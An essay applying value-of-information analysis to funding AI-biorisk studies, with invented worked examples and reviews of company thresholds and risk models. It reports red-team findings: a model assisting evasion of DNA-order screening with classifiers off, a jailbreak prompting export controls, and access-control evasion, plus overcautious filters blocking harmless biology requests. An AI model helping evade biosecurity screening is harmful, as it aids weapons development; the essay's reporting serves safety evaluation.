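# Value-of-Information Analysis for Choosing Which AI-Bio Risk Studies to Fund

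## What is the value of a study, and why calculate it for AI and biological risk?

Value-of-information analysis estimates, before a study begins, how much its result would be worth to someone making a decision. The analyst lists the options, the uncertainties, and how each option would turn out in each possible case, then estimates how likely the study's result is to lead to a better choice, and how much better. Health economists have used the method for decades to choose among clinical trials. Funders of research on AI and biology face a similar choice. Experts disagree widely about how much AI models raise the risk of a deliberate or accidental biological catastrophe. Many kinds of study could narrow the disagreement, but funders can't afford them all.

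### The dispute over AI and biological risk

Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* raises concerns about AI design tools that might help create new biological weapons, automated laboratories that someone could direct remotely, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots), which could give many more people the knowledge to work with dangerous pathogens. Much of the same knowledge is useful in medicine. Chivers's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". The number of tools is also growing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

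In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) report dialogues with three models from 2024. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They also dispute the usual reassurance that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and cannot fully put into words. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The dialogues are decent evidence that correct instructions are available, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could carry them out, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

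*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research available at the end of 2024 and found it thin. It identified four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack. One had at most 12 students and did not compare them with people using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift (how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with the internet alone). A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 made this comparison, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but published too few details for anyone to judge the result.

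Besides criticizing the small samples, Peppin and colleagues noted that they knew of no study connecting better information to success at the later stages of an attack, when the attacker must obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the product. They concluded that the models available at the time "do not pose an immediate risk", and left open what future models might do.

Those models are now long out of date, and the companies' assessments changed soon afterwards. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI concluded by April 2025 that its models were approaching its "high risk" level. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance 2.53-fold on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, and it switched on stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), in September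 2026 the company described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Cases like these show that some people put models to worrying uses, but it is harder to say how much the models helped them.

All this leaves the sceptical argument intact, because it mainly concerns the user's laboratory skill rather than how good the models are. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points to two Soviet weapons that one institute designed and other sites had to produce. The production sites received extensive protocols and samples but still failed until the designers came to help in person. One site needed five years. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which a written protocol cannot, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a user without the background cannot tell good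 advice from bad. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, likewise argues that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship. If they are right, a model could score much higher on written tests with little effect on the danger, whereas if Brent and McKelvey are right, those tests measure much of what determines it.

Uplift is hard to measure whichever side is right. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) names uncertain biological data, variation between environments and tacit knowledge as obstacles to quantifying it. Even a measured uplift does not by itself give the probability of a catastrophe. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concerns the step from companies' test results to the overall risk of an attack, and notes "much expert debate" about how seriously to take the threat.

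Researchers have several kinds of study to choose from:

- Benchmarks put biology questions to a model on its own and often compare its score with experts' scores.
- Planning exercises ask people with and without a model to write a plan, which specialists then grade.
- Laboratory trials have people do physical biology work with and without a model, as in the Active Site trial of 153 novices (people with little or no laboratory experience).
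- Safeguard tests try to obtain help that a model ought to refuse.
- Monitoring looks for worrying requests in the real use of a model.
- Expert surveys collect probabilities from people who know the field.
- Risk models combine such findings into an estimate of how likely an attack or accident is.

### Where the method comes from

*Priority setting for research in health care* (Philips, Claxton and colleagues, 2006) argues that research results are valuable only if they inform specific decisions. It therefore objects to ranking research by the burden of disease, as some health funders have done. A study of a minor disease may settle a choice that doctors face every day, while no proposed study of a far deadlier disease would change anyone's treatment. The same objection applies to dividing research money among possible catastrophes by the size of the danger. The scale of a possible pandemic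 is a reason to care about the decisions that affect it, but it does not show that any particular study would improve one of them.

Value-of-information analysis starts from the decision that a study could inform. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, credit Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with first setting out the concepts in detail, in 1961. In *Information value theory* (1966), Ronald Howard considered the probabilities of events together with their economic consequences, and argued that one can assign a numerical value to removing or reducing any uncertainty. Probabilities alone are not enough, because a coin toss is as uncertain as an event can be, yet knowing the result in advance is worth nothing to someone who has not bet on it. Engineers, environmental risk analysts and health economists adopted the method. Philips and colleagues cite a review that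 found 44 applications, 18 of them in medicine.

One of the clearest early demonstrations of the method in health was a study of an Alzheimer's drug. The drug's clinical trial had followed patients for only 24 weeks, so nobody knew how long the benefit lasted. *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis* (Claxton, Neumann and colleagues, 2000) estimated the duration from the judgements of 13 clinical experts and gave it a wide range of possible values. On average, the drug was worth $1,220 more per patient than it cost over about four years. But there was a 32% chance that it was not worth its cost, so health services would have rejected it under the usual rules of statistical significance.

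Claxton and colleagues thought that this treated two separate decisions as one. A health service has to use one treatment or the other today, and it should use the one with the better expected result. By their estimate, refusing the drug for lack of significance would have cost American patients the equivalent of $1,064 million. Uncertainty matters for the second decision, which is whether to pay for more research. They estimated that removing all of it would be worth $339 million. Knowing how long the drug worked was worth $270 million by itself, while information on direct costs, indirect costs and quality of life was worth less than $40 million in each case. They estimated these separate values by fixing one group of inputs at a time at its expected value, which is rougher than the formula given below. The results suggested running a trial with longer follow-up, although such a trial costs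 more than a survey of prices.

In the Alzheimer's case, as in the biological one, the most important number came from expert opinion. Critics of the approach had long said that such inputs are too speculative to calculate with. Claxton and colleagues answered that someone has to speculate whenever data are missing, and that an explicit calculation at least exposes the guesses to debate. Their answer seems right, if incomplete, because a funder who declines to write down a probability still relies on one when choosing which study to pay for.

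Researchers are still developing ways to use the method to rank health research. Wang, Pechlivanoglou and Heath (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research*, extend it so that a funder can compare studies that make an estimate of an average more precise with studies that identify which patients benefit.

### The four quantities

Let *d* be an option, *θ* the unknown quantities, and *NB*(*d*, *θ*) the net benefit, in money, of choosing *d* when the unknowns turn out to be *θ*. *E* denotes an average weighted by probability. Without further information, the best choice is the option with the highest average net benefit. Each measure below compares that average with the net benefit the same person could expect if they learned something before choosing.

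The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is what it would be worth to remove all uncertainty before deciding. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, with the notation slightly simplified:

$$\text{EVPI} = E_{\theta}\left[\max_d NB(d,\theta)\right] - \max_d E_{\theta}\left[NB(d,\theta)\right]$$

In the left term, the decision-maker learns *θ* and then picks the best option for it, while in the right term they have to pick one option for every possible *θ*. The difference between the terms, the EVPI, is the most that any study can be worth, so a proposal that costs more can be rejected without further analysis.

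The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is what it would be worth to know one uncertain quantity exactly, here *φ*, while the others stay uncertain:

$$\text{EVPPI}(\varphi) = E_{\varphi}\left[\max_d E_{\theta\mid\varphi}\left[NB(d,\theta)\right]\right] - \max_d E_{\theta}\left[NB(d,\theta)\right]$$

The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the measure for deciding what to study. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (Johnson, Woodcock and colleagues, 2019) recommends calculating it for every input to a model and dropping further research on inputs that score low. For inputs with no data, the guide advises using a deliberately wide range of possible values. If the EVPPI is still low, a funder can skip research on that input with some confidence.

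Real studies are imperfect. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is what the imperfect result *y* of one particular study is worth, before subtracting its cost:

$$\text{EVSI}(y) = E_{y}\left[\max_d E_{\theta\mid y}\left[NB(d,\theta)\right]\right] - \max_d E_{\theta}\left[NB(d,\theta)\right]$$

For each result the study might produce, the analyst updates the probabilities and finds the best option under them, then averages over the results. EVSI cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the result. If a study informs only *φ*, its EVSI cannot exceed the EVPPI of *φ*.

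Jackson and colleagues subtract the cost of the study from its EVSI and stop there. Research on AI and biology calls for two further deductions. Models improve quickly, so a result loses value with age. And some results create an information hazard, meaning that true information, once released, helps someone cause harm. The net value of a study is then

$$\text{Net value} = k \times \text{EVSI} - C - H$$

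where *k* is the share of the value left after ageing, *C* is the money cost and *H* is the expected harm from the information released. With *H* in the formula, a study can do worse than waste its budget. The decision-maker can ignore a result, but cannot stop an attacker from reading it.

### An invented example

Suppose that a government can spend $2.5 billion a year on a programme that halves the annual probability of an outbreak costing $1 trillion. The programme and all its figures are invented, to keep the arithmetic simple. If the annual probability without the programme is *p*, the yearly net gain from acting, in billions of dollars, is

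$$0.5 \times p \times 1{,}000 - 2.5$$

The gain is zero when *p* = 2.5 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.005, or 0.5%. This is the decision threshold, the level of risk above which acting is better than not acting. The formula treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. A government more averse to rare disasters would assign the outbreak a higher cost, which would lower its threshold.

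Now suppose the government does not know *p*. It thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the annual risk is 0.1% and 0.2 that it is 1.0%.

| Annual risk | Probability | Yearly gain from acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 | −$2.0 billion | Do not act |
| 1.0% | 0.2 | +$2.5 billion | Act |
| 0.28% (the mean) | | −$1.1 billion | Do not act |

The mean risk is below the threshold, so on present knowledge the government should not act, although there is a one in five chance that this is a mistake. With perfect information, there is a 0.2 probability that the government would learn that the risk is 1.0%, start the programme and gain $2.5 billion. Otherwise, it would learn that the risk is 0.1% and gain nothing, because its decision would not change. The EVPI for one year's decision is therefore 0.2 × $2.5 billion, or $500 million. The annual risk is the only unknown here,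 so its EVPPI is also $500 million.

A real study would sometimes be wrong. Imagine one that gives an alarming result 70% of the time when the risk is high, and 10% of the time when it is low. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After an alarm, then, the probability that the risk is high is 0.14 ÷ 0.22, or about 64%. The mean risk rises to 0.67%, which is above the threshold, and the government should act. If there is no alarm, the mean falls to 0.17% and the government should stay as it was. Only the alarms change anything, and their value in billions of dollars is

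$$0.14 \times 2.5 - 0.08 \times 2.0 = 0.19$$

So the EVSI is $190 million. The other $310 million of the EVPI is lost to the study's errors, with $150 million lost to missed cases and $160 million to false alarms. The study misses 30% of high-risk cases and raises a false alarm in only 10% of low-risk ones, but false alarms cost slightly more in total because the low-risk case is four times as likely before the study. If the study cost $20 million (also invented), $170 million would remain before subtracting anything for the ageing of its findings or for harm from the information.

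### Results that move beliefs and change nothing

In the invented example, the government should act once it thinks the high-risk case is more than about 44% likely, the point at which the mean risk reaches 0.5%. It initially puts that probability at 20%. A study has no value for this decision if none of its possible results would raise the probability above 44%.

Such a study can still be informative in the ordinary sense. Suppose a study gives an alarm in 95% of high-risk cases, compared with 70% for the study above, but also in 40% of low-risk cases. An alarm raises the probability of high risk from 20% to 37%, and no alarm lowers it to 2%. A researcher could fairly call either result a finding. But the mean risk is 0.44% after an alarm and 0.12% without one, both below 0.5%. The government would do the same thing whatever the study found, so the study's EVSI is zero, and any money spent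 on it is a loss for the programme.

A study's value also depends on starting beliefs. A sceptical official who gives the high-risk case a probability of 5% would find even the more accurate study, with 10% false alarms, worthless for this choice, because an alarm would raise the official's mean risk to only 0.34%. Perfect information would still be worth $125 million to the same official, who therefore has reason to pay for a study, but only one with far fewer false alarms.

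A study can be worth nothing for one decision and still be valuable for another. If the invented programme cost $2.0 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion, and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to 0.4%. The original mean of 0.28% would still be too low to justify the programme. But an alarm from the study with 40% false alarms, which raises the mean to 0.44%, would now be enough to start it. That study, previously worth nothing, would have an EVSI of $90 million.

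## Which decisions could the evidence change?

The example programme has one decision-maker with one choice, but evidence on AI and biology reaches several. AI companies set safeguards and decide who may use a model. Governments write rules for DNA suppliers and model testing. Funders divide money between AI safeguards and general defences such as protective equipment. A study might change how a funder divides its money even if it would change nothing at a company.

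### AI companies

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' third-party record of company policies, a model now reaches CB-2 only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The previous wording referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, and a study designed around the old wording would now test for something slightly different.

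Anthropic's stricter safeguards of May 2025, which it calls ASL-3, were a precaution at the lower level, adopted because the company could not rule out dangerous uplift, according to a summary of the *System card* for Claude Opus 4. It has treated later models the same way. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. It did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either.

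OpenAI's corresponding levels are High and Critical. In the 2025 version of its framework, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI decided in July 2025 to treat the launch of ChatGPT agent as High and activate the matching safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's latest assessment, from November 2026, which again rates both new models High for biology. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, doubts that they deserve a Critical rating but is "not so confident that they don't". Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning level, which is below its main threshold.

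The companies therefore adopted safeguards before anyone had shown that a model made an attack easier in practice, so another test of the same capability would change little. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, found that the model scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. Experts scored 21.6%. OpenAI already treated its models as High, so a score a few points higher or lower would probably not have affected the release.

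Another finding in the same assessment did lead to a change before release. SecureBio tested whether the model would help people get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI normally relies on both the model's own refusals and separate classifiers, which are small AI systems that flag risky requests. With the classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in this test, but the new model refused only 2.1%. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. The updated version with classifiers off refused every request. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

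Safety probably improved only modestly, because versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. The second layer matters when someone gets past the classifiers or OpenAI disables them for a trusted customer. Still, few studies lead to a change within a week.

Sometimes a safeguard isn't running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed its biology classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the discovery of this gap led the company to revise its assessment of the risk from known weapons for the worse, although it still rates that risk as low. An audit of where the classifiers were running could have closed the gap early, while more proof that the models were capable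 would have done nothing to close it.

Evidence can also lead a company to relax its safeguards. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests. By August it had rewritten its biology classifier's rules, which took several weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%, while virology and toxicology stayed restricted. Anthropic had learned that the safeguards restricted ordinary users more than they needed to. It was no less worried about the model, which its own tests had found could give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift". Measurements of how often a filter blocks legitimate work bear directly on how strict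 the filter should be, even though they look less like risk research than a virology test does.

Another decision is who gets past the filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two sets of conditions. Anyone can use Fable, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Monitoring real use helps inform this decision. In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quote Anthropic's conclusion, based on the five worrying cases it disclosed in September, that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls. That is a reason to check applicants and accounts more closely, regardless of the next benchmark result.

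A positive finding ought to matter most at the higher threshold, CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of Anthropic's trial with expert teams. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher number would have triggered it. Anyone valuing such a trial needs to know which result would count as crossing the threshold before they can estimate how likely the trial is to produce it.

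It is also unclear how much would change if a model did cross the CB-2 threshold. According to gentic.news, Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only the first. If that report is right, a finding that a model had reached CB-2 would probably lead to tighter vetting or a delay at Anthropic, but it might have a larger effect on governments and on companies that have taken fewer precautions.

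### Rule-in and rule-out evidence

Rule-in evidence is strong enough to show that a danger is present, and rule-out evidence is strong enough to show that it is absent. A model that fails simple biology questions is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, so companies could use question-and-answer tests as rule-out evidence, but only while their models were failing them. Passing difficult questions doesn't show that the danger is present, because a user may still lack the laboratory skill to use the answers.

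In the calculations above, an alarm from the first invented study is seven times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, so it is good rule-in evidence. An alarm from the second study is much weaker evidence because its false-alarm rate is 40%. But the absence of an alarm from the second study is twelve times as likely when the risk is low as when it is high, so it is good rule-out evidence.

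Which study is worth more depends on what the government believes at the start, and so on whether it is already running the programme:

| Initial probability that the risk is high | Choice without a study | EVSI of the rule-in study | EVSI of the rule-out study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Do not act | $190 million | $0 |
| 60% | Act | $270 million | $405 million |
| 90% | Act | $0 | $7.5 million |

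When the probability of danger is 20%, only a convincing alarm can change the government's decision. At 60%, the government is already paying for the programme and another alarm would not change that, so a study has value only if it might show that the government can stop. The rule-out study is better at this because it rarely misses a real danger, so the government can trust it when it raises no alarm. At 90%, even this study is worth little, because a no-alarm result lowers the probability only to 43%, just under the 44% at which the government would stop.

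AI companies are somewhere in the lower two rows for CB-1 and in the top row for CB-2. To relax its CB-1 safeguards substantially, a company would need a study that could show that novices still fail with the best current model and plenty of time. The burden of proof has also changed between the two thresholds. Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 because it could not show that the danger was absent, whereas its CB-2 decisions depend on whether anyone has shown that the danger is present. gentic.news argues that weak measurement therefore biases CB-2 decisions towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels as a remedy. The argument is a good one, because a trial that cannot detect a capability will produce a negative result, which currently has the same consequence as real safety.

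### Governments

The US government can act within days on a specific failure in a model. Anthropic released Fable on June 9, 2026, and on June 12 the government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos (Patro 2026, *Fable is not a useful model*). Anthropic could no longer serve the models to anyone who was not a US citizen, and it withdrew them because it had no practical way to check citizenship. The government lifted the controls after a couple of weeks of negotiation. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault 2026) attributes the controls to a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, which a new classifier blocks in over 99% of cases.

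Permanent rules take longer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the customer and the requested sequence. The White House published a framework for such screening in April 2024, and six months later, in October, the National Institutes of Health issued requirements for the researchers it funds. The Federation of American Scientists describes the arrangement as working through incentives tied to funding.

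Screening DNA orders is useful even against an attacker who has never used a chatbot. If it is worth its cost whether or not AI adds to the danger, a study of uplift has no value for deciding whether to require it, however large the measured uplift. Evidence is more likely to change how the rules are designed. On SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8%. A regulator could use a result like that to demand better screening software or closer checks on customers, and could then test whether the changes worked. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) judged many possible measures by feasibility and likely effect. One of the seven groups they put first includes reviewing order data and audit logs before DNA synthesis. Evidence about which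 of these checks catch dangerous orders would be immediately useful.

In September 2026, Bettelheim and Owens described the American system for testing AI models as one of voluntary consultations between companies and federal officials. They report growing calls for mandatory review, possibly by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. A general warning about the risk is unlikely to settle whether to require review. In a survey they cite of more than 100 national security experts, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable nevertheless named evidence as the main constraint on reducing the risk. These views are compatible, because an official who believes that the danger has grown still doesn't know which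 test to require, or what score should delay a release. A study showing which tests predict performance in a laboratory would help with that choice more than another survey.

### Funders

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. For work on AI and biology, its *Request for Proposals* prioritizes safeguards that help detect or deter misuse, and evaluations credible enough to "unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". One of its examples is a "rule-in" evaluation of whether models can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens. This example fits the calculation above fairly well, because it concerns the higher threshold, where the companies have not yet concluded that the danger is present, and is meant to produce results that could change their minds.

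The same call covers masks, air filters and other ways to slow the spread of a disease. These work against an airborne pathogen regardless of who made it or what help they had. A higher estimate of the risk from AI therefore strengthens the case for both masks and AI safeguards, so it may not change how the money is divided.

Evidence on whether safeguards will last bears more directly on how to divide the funding. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much safeguards reduce the risk, but a company's safeguards protect only its own models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a capable user can remove its refusals. Coefficient Giving asks for research on how quickly such models are catching up on biological capabilities. If they are a few months behind the leading models, a better classifier at one company adds only a few months of protection, and the next million dollars would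 probably do more good if spent on stockpiling masks. If they are several years behind, that would favour spending it on the classifier.

A funder can act on such a finding fairly quickly. Coefficient Giving closed applications on May 11, aimed to reply by the end of June, and expected a full investigation to take another one or two months. On that schedule, a grant would take three or four months from application, which is slower than a company repairing a model but faster than most rule-making.

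### If-then commitments

Coefficient Giving's criterion concerns the quality of the evidence, while an if-then commitment concerns the response to it. A company or government making such a commitment states in advance what step it will take if a test gives a certain result. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop of about 25 experts, held alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where there was strong support for tying concrete triggers to responses chosen beforehand.

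The main advantage of committing in advance to a response is that people agree on what a result means before they know whom it will inconvenience. Once a finished model is waiting for release, people tend to treat any doubt about a test as a reason to go ahead. A funder can also work out beforehand what a study might achieve, because the trigger and the response are written down.

Anthropic has moved somewhat in the other direction. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on its Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. There is a decent argument for this, because a fixed threshold is only as reliable as the test behind it, and models now score near the maximum on many of the tests.

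Committing in advance to act on a study's result can lose money. If a government with the original 20% belief promised to start the programme after any alarm from the invented rule-out study, it would gain $2.5 billion in the 19% of cases where the alarm was right and lose $2.0 billion in the 32% where it was wrong, for an average loss of $165 million. EVSI cannot be negative for a government that is free to ignore the result, but an if-then commitment removes that freedom. The same promise attached to the rule-in study would keep its full value of $190 million, because acting on those alarms is the right choice anyway.

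A government or company should commit to acting on a test's result only if the test produces few enough false alarms, and a funder paying for such a test should ask who has agreed to act on the result.

### The chance that anyone acts

All this assumes that decision-makers respond sensibly to evidence, and they may not. A company has commercial reasons to doubt an alarming result, and a government may be busy with something else. Let *q* be the probability that the decision-maker acts on the result. If they ignore it, they do what they would have done anyway, and the study gains them nothing. The net value of a study becomes

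$$\text{Net value} = q \times k \times \text{EVSI} - C - H$$

The terms for ageing, cost and harm are the same as before. Only the benefit shrinks when *q* falls.

In the example, if the chance of being heeded is 30%, the rule-in study is worth $57 million instead of $190 million. That still exceeds its invented cost of $20 million, as it would at any *q* above about 11% (leaving aside ageing and harm). The objection is therefore a reason to lower the estimate, and to reject an expensive study with an indifferent audience, but not to give up on research in general.

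Raising *q*, the chance that the government heeds a study, can be worth more than improving the study. Perfect information is worth $500 million to a government certain to use it, but $150 million if the chance is 30%. With an if-then commitment that raised the chance to 90%, the flawed rule-in study would be worth $171 million, more than perfect information at 30%.

The multiplication is slightly too simple because it treats officials as equally likely to act on true and false alarms. If they check an alarm before acting, they will discard more of the false ones, and the study will lose less value than the formula implies. False alarms can also make people less willing to listen next time. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of BioWatch, an American programme for detecting biological agents released in cities. Naturally occurring microbes often set it off, which undermined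 trust in it and complicated the response.

Nobody has good estimates of *q* for AI and biology, but the cases from 2026 offer some guidance. OpenAI fixed the weakness within a week of SecureBio finding it, because the defect was specific, OpenAI could fix it itself, and it had given SecureBio access to look for such problems. A study of whether models help experts with novel weapons has none of these advantages. Its result would be open to dispute, and the response might be to hold back a valuable product. Differences in *q* can reverse the ranking of two studies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard test is worth $50 million if heeded and another study is worth $190 million if heeded. If the test has a 90% chance of being heeded and the other study has a 20% chance, the test has the higher expected value, at $45 million compared with $38 million.

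Decisions to act are also not always carried out, as the eleven months of unfiltered contractor conversations showed, so an estimate of *q* has to include the chance that someone carries the decision out. The cheapest way for a funder to improve the estimate is to ask the company or agency concerned, before paying for a study, to say in writing what it would do after each possible result.

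## Which unknowns in the risk are worth resolving?

So far the example programme has had a single unknown, the annual risk of an outbreak. No study can measure that risk directly, because such outbreaks are too rare to count. Researchers can instead study how many people would try to cause an outbreak, how often they would succeed, and how much harm would follow. An analyst multiplies these factors to estimate the risk, and can then use EVPPI, the expected value of knowing one of them exactly, to decide which is worth studying.

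### Multiplying the factors

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the usual formula for biological risk, which multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the expected harm from a success. An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the earlier ones worked.

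Help with one stage of an attack can raise the overall risk a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose an attack has three stages, with invented chances of success of 90%, 20% and 50%. The overall chance is 9%. An AI model that doubled the second figure would raise the overall chance to 18%, while one that made the first stage certain would raise it only to 10%. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a test of the first stage while adding little to the overall risk.

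*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts to estimate how a model's abilities would alter each risk factor. To save effort, it skips this for a few factors that AI is unlikely to change, such as a number of attempts that depends on something other than AI, or a step that most attackers could already complete. That is sensible for estimating how much danger AI adds, but it is a poor guide to what to study, because a factor that AI doesn't change can still determine whether a programme is worth its cost.

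### The six factors in GovAI's model

The GovAI report on bioterrorism applies this approach to one kind of attack, in which up to five people, acting for no state or organisation, try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. It multiplies six factors, with separate estimates for people with different training.

| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others | Evidence, as GovAI rates it |
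|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Share who could make a known virus in a good laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Low |
| Share of those who could also do it in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Low |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
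| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

For the third row, the report gives graduates a 50% chance in its text but 26% or 33% in its tables. These figures differ by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty in some of the other rows.

The estimate of the number of people is based largely on education and wealth statistics, and the estimate of the number of deaths is based largely on the history of natural epidemics. GovAI had to estimate laboratory success by combining earlier estimates, error rates in other technical work, a survey and interviews. Some of the experts interviewed thought even a biology PhD would struggle to make a virus outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources and courses.

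Evidence about intent is even weaker. In GovAI's comparison of several kinds of rare violence, past attempts to obtain biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and known attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1. Some forecasters gave answers as high as 100. Public records probably miss many cases. For one toxin, they imply about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists felt strongly that the true number of people intending to use it was above ten.

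Together, the estimates imply that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today and the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. GovAI then supposes that AI enables another 10% of graduates to make a virus in the laboratory and helps people plan the rest of the attack. The number of capable people would rise elevenfold, to 981,000, and the annual chance would rise sevenfold, to 1.05%. The chance would rise by less because most of the newly capable people have less training, and GovAI assumes that such people are less likely to try.

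The risk also depends on how long people persist. GovAI assumes that of the people who would spend a month on an attack, only 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Yet the survey answers imply that about 85% of successes among graduates would come from people who worked for at least six months. To raise the number of successes much, AI would have to help people who currently give up after three to six months. How fast a novice learns with a model may therefore matter more than whether they could eventually succeed.

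The factors also affect one another. Expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rose, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rose, to one per million. If both rose, expected deaths would pass 100,000. The two could well rise together, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. For this reason, GovAI doubles the rate of attempts among people without a biology PhD in its AI scenario.

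Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, reviewed the model. Their median estimates were close to the report's, at 0.1% a year without the new AI abilities and 0.6% with them. But they had read a draft containing the report's estimates before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would have been.

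### What experts expected in 2025

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoided that problem. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. More than half of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work. The researchers asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI passed certain tests by early 2026.

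The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Some of the other 12 abilities in the survey raised it by a similar amount. The top forecasters gave similar answers.

OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants had not expected AI to do so until after 2030. Models had probably also passed a second test in the survey, which used long written questions about biological threats. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that their own estimate of the risk should have risen fivefold.

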